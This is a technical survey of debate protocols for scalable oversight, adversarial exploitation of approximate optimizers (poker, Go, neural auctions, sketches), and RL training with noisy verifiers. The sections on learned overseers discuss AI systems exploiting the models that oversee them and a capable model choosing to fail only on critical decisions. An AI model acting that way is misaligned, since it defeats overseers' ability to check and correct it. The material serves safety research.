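Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can use an interactive proof to check any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time. But the verifier needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, so the theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. For example, judging a legal contract involves asking people what they think of each clause, and nobody can write their judgement as a formula.

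Chen and colleagues recover soundness with a single prover if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. Suppose a conclusion rests on a million judgements and stays the same if up to 1% of them are wrong. A cheating prover must falsify more than 10,000 of them to change the conclusion. If the prover commits to all its answers first, the chance that 1,400 random checks miss every false answer is less than one in a million. The full protocol also makes the prover show that the conclusion follows from the answers, which requires no further human judgement.

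Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for all computations. If the output depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Contracts can be like this, since a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this fails if most of them make the same mistake.

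### What debate tries to inherit

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI models to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true, useful information. They aimed to keep the soundness of an interactive proof when the answer depends on human judgement. The judge may not need any randomness, because the main protection against lies is an opponent rewarded for exposing them.

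*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge of a debate may need to read very little. One debater writes down the result of every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million yes-or-no steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to locate the step and 3 for its output and two inputs. The paper also shows that giving the judge random bits only slightly reduces how much the judge must read.

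A random spot-check would find a single wrong step only once in a million attempts, whereas the debate finds it every time if the opponent can spot it. Chen and colleagues criticize debate for relying on a capable opponent. Debate requires two models of equal ability, at least one with an incentive to be truthful.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win using only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper proves that this is possible for any polynomial-time computation that consults human judgement, and that the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

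Their basic protocol assumes that a human judge always gives the same answer to the same question. A second protocol allows for varying answers:

1. At each step, debater A states the probability that a human would answer yes.
2. A and B each supply a random number without seeing the other's. The sum, ignoring any whole part, decides whether the step counts as a yes or a no. The result is fair if either number is random.
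3. B can stop the debate at any step and claim that A's probability is wrong.
4. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares the result with A's probability.

In their example, the debaters review studies of caffeine and learning. Debater A leaves out one study, predicting that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If debater B objects, human raters examine only that study.

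The number of judgements the protocol needs grows with the square of K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgements. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. A conclusion that requires 1,000 yes answers has a K of about 1,000, because lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that all of them are yes from 100% to 37%. For such a conclusion, the protocol needs more judgements than checking every answer would. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed question, though a computer-checked version uses different constants.

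Each debate gives the right result at least 60% of the time, so taking the majority result of about 700 repetitions is enough to reduce the error rate to one in a million. But repetition doesn't help if the human judges are consistently wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and that the honest debater can write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end.

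The last assumption is restrictive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to write out. The debaters would then have to break the question into parts and expand only the disputed ones.

### Obfuscated arguments

Breaking questions into parts gives a dishonest debater a new strategy. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people, many about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

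Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a very large number is prime. Fast tests can prove that it isn't without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but may be unable to tell which, because that would require factoring the number, which may be impractical. Each further split of the range poses the same problem.

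Barnes and Christiano describe a general strategy in which the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten independent sub-claims, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is false, but the honest debater may not know which.

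An honest but complicated argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden error. In both cases, one debater says that every step is very likely to be right, and the other says that there is probably an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

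### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task from finding a false sub-claim to estimating the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover, Alice, breaks a question into sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. The debate continues on that sub-claim, with larger rewards at each level, until a human judges the last one.

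Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides an error in the same way at the next level, his estimate will be off by about one point. Obfuscation therefore helps her very little.

In general, Bob can find suitable probabilities by playing repeatedly against copies of Alice and adjusting his estimates whenever she finds an error, much as an online learner would. He only needs to give estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, which he doesn't need to know himself.

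An honest Alice needs a *ρ-stable* argument. In such an argument, if each sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all its sub-claims to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a true conclusion.

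The main theorem covers the equilibrium of this game, where Bob plays his best response to Alice and she chooses her strategy knowing that he will. If the assumptions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. For example, with ρ = 4, five levels of sub-claims and ε = 1%, she is right on more than 95% of questions. This guarantee requires that, on all but about 2.4 questions in a million, her arguments are stable and she can answer every sub-question. Training must also bring both players within about 2.4 millionths of their best possible rewards.

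The bound on Bob's computation is also large. One factor grows eightfold with each additional sub-claim, reaching about a billion for ten sub-claims, and another is about 170 billion in the example above. Real training might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded, because a dishonest Alice gets a lower reward against a good Bob. A high reward could also mean that Bob is playing badly, so developers would need separate evidence that he isn't. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

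### How repeated queries use up a secret

Freivalds' check can easily draw new random bits for every test. If it reused the same random vector r, each verdict would reveal part of r. A contractor could change one entry in column j and see whether the result passed. If it passed, bit j of r must be 0, and the contractor could put anything in that column from then on. Finding such a column takes about two attempts on average.

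In statistics, the secret is often a random sample of data, which is much harder to replace. Suppose a company tests predictors on 1,000 hidden yes-or-no cases, and the answers are coin flips, so no predictor can be right more than half the time on new cases. An analyst submits 1,000 random predictors, sees each one's score, reverses every predictor that scored below 50%, and then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined predictor will be right on about 79% of the hidden cases but only 50% of new ones.

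Adding noise to the scores slows this down. If the company adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the same attack reaches only about 60%, and the analyst needs 11 times as many queries to get back to 79%. The noise also makes the scores less accurate for honest users.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turned this idea into a theorem. They used *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one data point can affect the answers. An analyst who sees only such answers can't learn enough about the sample to fit its quirks. For a sample of n data points and a fixed accuracy, the limits are roughly as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

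| How the queries are answered | Number of accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Plain averages, queries fixed in advance | Exponential in n |
| Plain averages, adaptive queries | n |
| Averages plus noise, adaptive queries | n² |
| A very slow private method, adaptive queries | Exponential in n |

The slow method's running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes recorded for each data point. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no fast method can remain accurate for more than about n³ adaptive queries, assuming secure encryption is possible. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n² queries, which is the number that adding noise can answer accurately. It also showed that if each data point has on the order of n² attributes,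 the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

In Hardt and Ullman's proof, an analyst reconstructs the hidden sample using *fingerprinting codes*, which were designed to trace pirated films by giving each customer a slightly different copy. The analyst asks a batch of about n² questions, and accurate answers reveal one of the hidden data points. The analyst excludes that point from later questions and repeats the process. Once only a few points remain unknown, the analyst can easily find a question whose answer on the sample is far from the correct one.

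These are worst-case limits, and a typical analyst does less damage. Still, Dwork and colleagues note that the problem often appeared in Kaggle's data science competitions. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one test set, and those scores were frequently much better than their final scores on unused data. One remedy is to limit how often analysts can react to earlier answers. If the queries come in r batches, the sample needs to be only about r times as large as for queries fixed in advance.

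### Sketches of data streams

A *sketch* is a small summary of data that is too large to store. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes one that estimates the length of a vector with many entries. It multiplies each entry by a secret random sign, +1 or −1, and stores only the sum. On average, the square of this sum equals the vector's squared length. But if someone learns the signs and sends 10,000 entries equal to those signs, the true squared length is 10,000 and the estimate is 100 million. The system can't fix this by drawing new signs, because it no longer has the data.

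A larger sketch stores k such sums, with different secret weights. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) proves that about k² adaptive queries can force errors in nearly half of a batch of answers, while exponentially many queries fixed in advance would be safe. The attacker sends vectors that contain a signal and random noise. Accurate answers reveal how the sketch picks out the signal, and the attacker reshapes the noise until it hides the signal.

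The attack works even if the responder has unlimited computing power, knows the attack and changes the answering rule after every query. Known defences already last for about k² queries, where k is the size of the sketch, and no rule can do much better. Doubling the sketch size therefore allows about four times as many queries. The theorem covers only linear sketches of vectors with more than 40k entries, but it rules out defending such a sketch by keeping a fixed compressed view of the data and retraining only the part that interprets it.

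### Two views of learned overseers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that AI systems will exploit the learned models that oversee them. Most plans for making AI safe use helper models to train or check a main system. Every machine learning system that has faced a well-resourced attack on a non-trivial task has failed, so the helpers will probably have exploitable errors too. The article rates the risk by how the main system interacts with the helper:

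- **High** if the main system trains on the helper's scores, as in RLHF and debate, because training then rewards it for exploiting errors.
- **Low to medium** if it only imitates examples, because fooling the helper brings no reward.
- **Low to medium** if the helper only audits the finished system, which then can't learn by trial and error.

The query theorems support these distinctions. A single pass-or-fail audit reveals at most one bit about the auditor, while training may query a reward model millions of times. But the theorems show only that some attack would succeed, and ordinary training may not find it. The ratings are also subjective. So are the article's estimates of when researchers will make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation: a 20% chance before AI transforms society, 45% afterwards and 35% never. FAR.AI therefore favours *fault-tolerant* methods,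 which remain safe when a helper fails.

UK AISI is more optimistic about proofs. It plans to show that a training method such as debate would produce honest systems in all but a fraction ε of cases, given enough computing power and good human data. It would combine this with evidence that real training gets close to the result in the proof. A developer would have to show that the models learned to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that behaviour stays similar after deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. The debate theorems mainly address whether the game rewards correct answers.

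UK AISI's warning that a capable model might choose when it fails applies to the fourth. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 100 of which are critical, and ε is one in 10,000. If failures fall at random, we expect 0.01 critical failures. If the system chooses them, it can fail on all 100 critical decisions and still satisfy the guarantee.

Whether this can happen depends on what the probability in the theorem refers to. In prover-estimator debate, it refers to the choice of question, so the 5ε of wrong answers could all be on the questions that matter most. In Freivalds' check and doubly-efficient debate, the probability refers to random events during the check, so the guarantee holds for every question separately. This stronger guarantee requires stricter assumptions, such as an argument short enough to write out in full.

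In its *Learning Theory* agenda, UK AISI asks how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases. Training on new data during deployment limits only the average error, so one proposal is to check candidate actions before the system takes them. To handle errors by human judges, UK AISI suggests assuming that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and treating the result of a debate as uncertain whenever that many errors could reverse the conclusion. Such a protocol would have to withhold a verdict on any argument that depends on a few critical judgements, even when all of them are correct.

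## Measured exploitability in games, auctions and planning problems

Games, auctions and planning problems have exact rules and easily scored outcomes, so researchers have been able to measure how much is lost when an optimizer exploits an approximation error.

### Poker

The *exploitability* of a poker strategy is how much more a perfect opponent would win against it, on average, than against the best possible strategy. The perfect opponent knows the strategy but not the hidden cards. Researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who always folds loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

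In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues nearly solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes (*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*). They had two copies of an online learning algorithm play each other, each tracking a separate regret for every decision. As both players' regret per round shrinks, their strategies approach an equilibrium. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines. They then calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against the resulting strategy, which was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game on average. No opponent can do better than this, so the error is harmless. A perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have more than a one in 20 chance of ending up behind.

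No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size and has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the same method. The leading programs of 2016 instead solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. In that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition, the second- and third-placed programs lost by less than 0.02 big blinds per hand on average.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with an opponent that can look up the program's strategy. After each action, it updates the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then picks the bet with the highest expected value, assuming that nobody bets again. This opponent is far from perfect, but it plays legal poker, so exploitability is at least as high as its average winnings:

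| Program | Tester may bet in every round | Tester may bet only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 (second place) | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 (third place) | 2,429 | 3,302 |

All four programs lost more than four times as much against the stronger version of this tester as they would have by folding every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to the tester than Act1 did.

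The tester did better with fewer options, because when it could bet in every round, it bet before it had learned much about the program's cards. Judging only by the results with betting in every round, three of the four programs might have seemed fairly safe.

Another program kept full information about the cards but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. The tester lost 536 when limited to the same four actions, and an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent using them would win only 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the tester won 2,403. Nearly all of the weakness that these tests found therefore came from bet sizes the program had not considered.

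### Why a more detailed model can be worse

Simplifying a game less can make the resulting strategy more exploitable, and the effect is hard to predict. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using a six-card poker game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a small bet per hand. When both players could tell all the cards apart, it rose to 360. In a no-limit version where the only bet was all-in, adding a pot-sized bet raised exploitability from 238 to 373, but a still larger set of bet sizes lowered it to 94.

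A cut-down version of their simplest example explains the problem. Each cell gives the player's payoff:

| | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 8 | 0 |
| Player plays B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model leaves out the opponent's action d. If it also leaves out the player's action A, the player has to choose B, which yields at least 5 in the real game. Adding A makes the model more complete, but the player then chooses A because it yields 8 against the modeled opponent, who cannot play d. A real opponent can play d and hold the player to 0.

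Waugh and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the model includes all the opponent's options. The optimizer then maximizes its true worst-case payoff, and giving it more options of its own can't lower that maximum. In the example, including d leads the player to choose B eight times out of nine, which guarantees about 5.3. But a model with all the opponent's options is usually too large to solve. In practice, more detail has often helped. Waugh and colleagues note that, roughly speaking, the program with the largest simplified game had won each year's competition.

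### Go

Go programs have a similar gap between average and worst-case performance, even though they play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. The best-known attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, overestimate the ring's safety and lose it. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, yet amateurs can beat the attacker.

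Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developer, was to add hand-made examples of the attack to KataGo's training. For the second, the researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive attackers. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original network's design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the table, "visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move. KataGo needs about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

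| Defending program | Visits | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Not given here |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |
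| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Not given here |

Defending against a known attack took fairly little compute. After each round of training, the defender usually beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time, and the final version beat all the earlier attackers. New attacks still succeeded, so a developer who tested only against the earlier attackers would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked. Most of these new attacks were variations on the same ring, with differences that a human player would find trivial.

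The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games at 256 visits, and it won almost no games at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

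Newer work on other games also finds that average strength is a poor guide to robustness. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched programs were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. It ran this test only once per defence, so some of the difference may be luck. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found that programs with strong results still made persistent mistakes in Connect Four and Chomp, where a computer can check every move against perfect play.

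### Auctions designed by neural networks

Nobody knows the revenue-maximizing truthful auction for even two bidders and two items, so researchers have trained neural networks to turn bids into allocations and payments. The best-known design, RegretNet, is trained to raise revenue, with a penalty for the amount a bidder can gain by lying, called "regret". To estimate regret, the training program starts from some bid and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most improves the bidder's payoff. This search can get stuck at a false bid that gains the bidder little and miss one that gains much more.

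*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) modifies RegretNet so that an integer program can find exactly the most profitable lie for given valuations. The paper compares this method with a 1,000-step search, which is much stronger than the 25-step search used in training. For one network with two bidders, two items and values between 0 and 1, the average gain from lying was 0.006 according to the search and 0.011 according to the exact method. Across nine comparisons, the search found between 53% and 84% of the exact figure. These percentages are approximate because the two methods used different random valuations.

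With one bidder and two items, the best truthful auction earns 0.55, but the networks appeared to earn between 0.57 and 0.59. Revenue above the optimum is another warning sign, because it is possible only if the auction isn't fully truthful. The figures also assume that bidders tell the truth even when they could gain by lying.

Curry and colleagues' certificates cover every possible lie, but only at the valuations they tested. Computation time also grows quickly with auction size, and each certificate took an average of 160 seconds with two bidders and three items. For larger auctions, researchers still rely on search.

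You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, checked how reliable such searches are. They tested three networks on auctions with three bidders and ten items, using each network's published search settings on the others. They also built a better search, which first finds the best lie about each item separately and then uses those lies as starting points. The table gives the average gain from lying, in thousandths:

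| Network | Its own search settings | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.40 | 1.62 |
| ALGnet | 1.56 | 4.78 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| RegretFormer | 5.17 | 10.59 | 144.02 | 365.80 |

The guided search found lies that gained bidders about 71 times as much as those found with RegretFormer's published settings, which used a single random starting point. RegretFormer also had the highest reported revenue, 6.18 against about 5.5 for the other two, but that figure assumes truthful bids, and bidders who found these lies would not bid truthfully.

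More computation didn't reliably produce a better search. RegretNet's search settings allow two million steps for each set of valuations, while ALGnet's allow only 90,000. Yet on RegretFormer, a search with ALGnet's settings found a gain nearly 14 times as large, because it changed the bids by much smaller amounts at each step. On RegretNet, a search with ALGnet's settings missed three quarters of the known gain.

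### Testing the tester

Because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak, researchers check an attacker's strength in several ways.

One way to test an exploit search is to run it on a case with a known answer. A poker player who always calls has an exploitability of about 50 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling's tester won only 34 when it could bet in every round, which showed that it was betting too early. When it bet only in the last two rounds, it won 49. You et al. compared their guided search with an exhaustive one in small auctions. With two bidders and two items, the guided search found a gain of 0.00071, and the true figure was 0.00072. However, good results on small problems don't guarantee that a search will work on large ones.

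Another check is to calculate the minimum gain that any competent attacker should achieve. A bidder can always lie about just one item, and the best such lie is easy to find. For ALGnet, with three bidders and ten items, that lie gained 0.00217. The published figure for the best lie of any kind was 0.00156, so the original search must have missed a more profitable lie.

The attacker also needs options that the designer left out, as the poker program with four actions shows. It must also train against the finished defence. In Go, attackers from earlier rounds were almost useless for judging the final program.

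Exact verification avoids these problems where it is feasible. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) verified that bidders in its learned single-item auctions could gain at most 0.0001 by lying. For ten auctions with larger networks, verification took between 21 and 100 minutes. But *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026), which handles bundles of items, estimates these gains by search and warns that more starting points or steps could reveal a more profitable lie.

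### Linear programs with slightly wrong data

An approximation error can do great damage even without an opponent, because the designer's own optimizer may choose a plan that depends on the error. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied this in 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard collection of linear programs. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

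One of these problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took its optimal solution and randomly changed the uncertain coefficients in one constraint by up to 0.1%. The solution then violated the constraint in half the trials. The average violation was 125% of the required amount, and in 18% of trials it exceeded 150%.

A small error can have a large effect when large terms nearly cancel. Suppose a constraint requires the difference between two quantities to be at least 1, and the optimizer picks 1,001 and 1,000. The plan meets the constraint exactly, but a 0.1% error in each quantity can change the difference by about 2, twice the required amount. Optimizers often pick plans that only just satisfy a constraint because leaving slack doesn't improve the objective. Random errors that are equally likely in either direction will break such a plan about half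 the time.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then solved the problems again with an uncertainty set around the doubtful coefficients. The robust solutions were almost as good as the original optima and didn't depend on those coefficients being exactly right. An ordinary optimizer wouldn't favor them, because its objective doesn't reward robustness. In other problems, robust solutions might fall further short of the original optima.

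### The US spectrum auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations so that it could sell the spectrum to wireless companies. It paid 175 broadcasters about $10 billion. The stations that stayed on air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another.

The buying side of the auction worked roughly like this:

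1. The FCC offers each station a high price to go off the air.
2. A program checks whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside all the stations that have quit the auction.
3. If it fits, the FCC lowers its offer, and the station can accept the lower price for now or quit and stay on air.
4. If it doesn't fit, its price stops falling and the FCC buys it at that price.

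The check in step 2 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. As *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains, if the checker ran out of time, the auction treated the station as not fitting. The FCC might then buy a station it didn't need or pay too much for one it did. But a time-out could never leave the FCC with more stations than it could place, because the auction treated a station as fitting only if the checker had found a working assignment of channels.

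An owner with only one station could not exploit these errors by lying. Suppose staying on air is worth $10 million to the owner and the current offer is $15 million. The owner should continue, because the price may stop at $15 million, and if the FCC makes a lower offer instead, the owner can still refuse it. Once the offer falls below $10 million, the owner should quit, because continuing risks having to sell at a loss. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) calls this strategy *obviously dominant*, meaning that the owner can see it is best without working out what anyone else will do. This holds even if the checker is inaccurate. Monotone greedy rules for ordinary auctions also accept some error without letting a single bidder profit from it.

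*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) replaced the FCC's custom-built checker with an off-the-shelf one in simulations, and found that the worse checker's errors made the auction less efficient and more expensive. The auction would still have been just as safe from lies by a single station.

Owners of several stations could also withhold one to raise the price of the rest. Suppose four stations compete for two remaining channels, so the FCC must buy two of them. One company owns stations A and B, each worth $10 million on air. Station C is worth $20 million to its owner and station D $50 million.

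| | Stations that stay on air | Stations the FCC buys | Price of each | The company's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is truthful | C and D | A and B | $20 million | $40 million |
| The company withholds A | A and D | B and C | $50 million | $60 million |

If everyone bids truthfully, D quits when the price falls to $50 million and C quits at $20 million. The channels are then full, so the price of A and B stops falling. If the company keeps A out of the auction, the channels fill up as soon as D quits. The company sells B for $50 million and keeps A, which is worth $10 million, while the FCC pays $100 million instead of $40 million.

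Withholding a station works even with a perfect checker, because the truthfulness guarantee assumes that each owner decides about only one station. It would also be hard to prove from the bids alone, since a withheld station looks just like one that its owner values highly.

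## Training experiments with errors planted in the verifier

Researchers can measure how a verifier's errors affect AI training by choosing a task that a program checks reliably and deliberately corrupting the program's verdicts. They train a model on the corrupted verdicts, then test it with the original program.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks with tests. A widely used method called GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question:

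1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, typically between 4 and 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

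If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, that answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If it accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that when a verifier's errors are random, a single number determines whether training helps or hurts:

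J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

The two shares are the true-positive rate, a, and the false-positive rate, b. Let w be the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

- The average reward is m = a(1 − w) + bw = a − Jw, and its standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)).
- Right answers have an average reward of a, so their average advantage is (a − m)/σ = Jw/σ.
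- Wrong answers have an average reward of b, so their average advantage is (b − m)/σ = −J(1 − w)/σ.

The gap between right and wrong answers is therefore J/σ. With a learning rate of η, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

Everything in this formula except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when J is above zero and come to dominate when it is below zero. At J = 0 the model drifts without improving. Learning is slow when w is close to 0 or 1, because most groups then contain only right or only wrong answers.

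Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. If half the model's answers are right, the mean reward m is 0.6 and its standard deviation σ is 0.49. Right answers then have an average advantage of 0.61 and wrong ones −0.61. A perfect verifier would give 1 and −1, so the errors make learning about 39% slower at this point. According to the theory, the model still reaches the same final accuracy if it trains for long enough.

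Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python tasks and flipping the verdicts of the tests at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt before training. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
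| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. However, training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up.

False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, and σ may explain why. When 87% of answers are wrong, accepting 70% of them produces many rewards, which raises σ and shrinks the advantages. The gap J/σ is about 0.68 for the verifier that makes only false positives and 1.56 for the one that makes only false negatives. This formula assumes very large groups, and in the experiment's groups of eight the gaps are about 0.60 and 0.75. Once nearly all answers are right, the verifier with only false positives should do better in theory. Rad and colleagues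 cite this late-stage prediction in support of their result that false positives do more harm, but it implies the opposite.

### Flipping single answers or whole groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained larger models on 374 short Python tasks with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, each group of answers had a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed. The original version, from April 2026, reported that with noise of up to 15%, the best score stayed within 2 percentage points of the best score without noise.

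A revised version added more runs of one model, Qwen3 8B. Late in training, the model's average score was less than 1 point below the noise-free score with up to 20% noise, 2 points below with 30%, and 8 points below with 40%. The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because the confidence interval at 20% noise ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and all the scores came from the same 90 test problems. The revised paper no longer claims a general threshold.

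The way the errors were grouped also mattered. With 10% noise, the best scores were:

| What the noise reversed | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| All results for the whole group | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| All results for a single answer | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Individual test results | 87.5% | 85.4% |

Reversing a whole group replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one, so training still moves in the right direction on average.

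Reversing the verifier's verdicts on single answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups at the same rate. J does not explain the difference, because it is 0.8 in both cases. One likely reason is the effect on questions the model has already mastered. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves them tied, so the group does not change the model. Reversing each verdict with a probability of 10% breaks the tie 81% of the time. If the verifier rejects just one of the 16, that correct answer gets an advantage of nearly −4.

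Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges, using one run for each judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of right answers, but more of the answers the smaller judge accepted were wrong.

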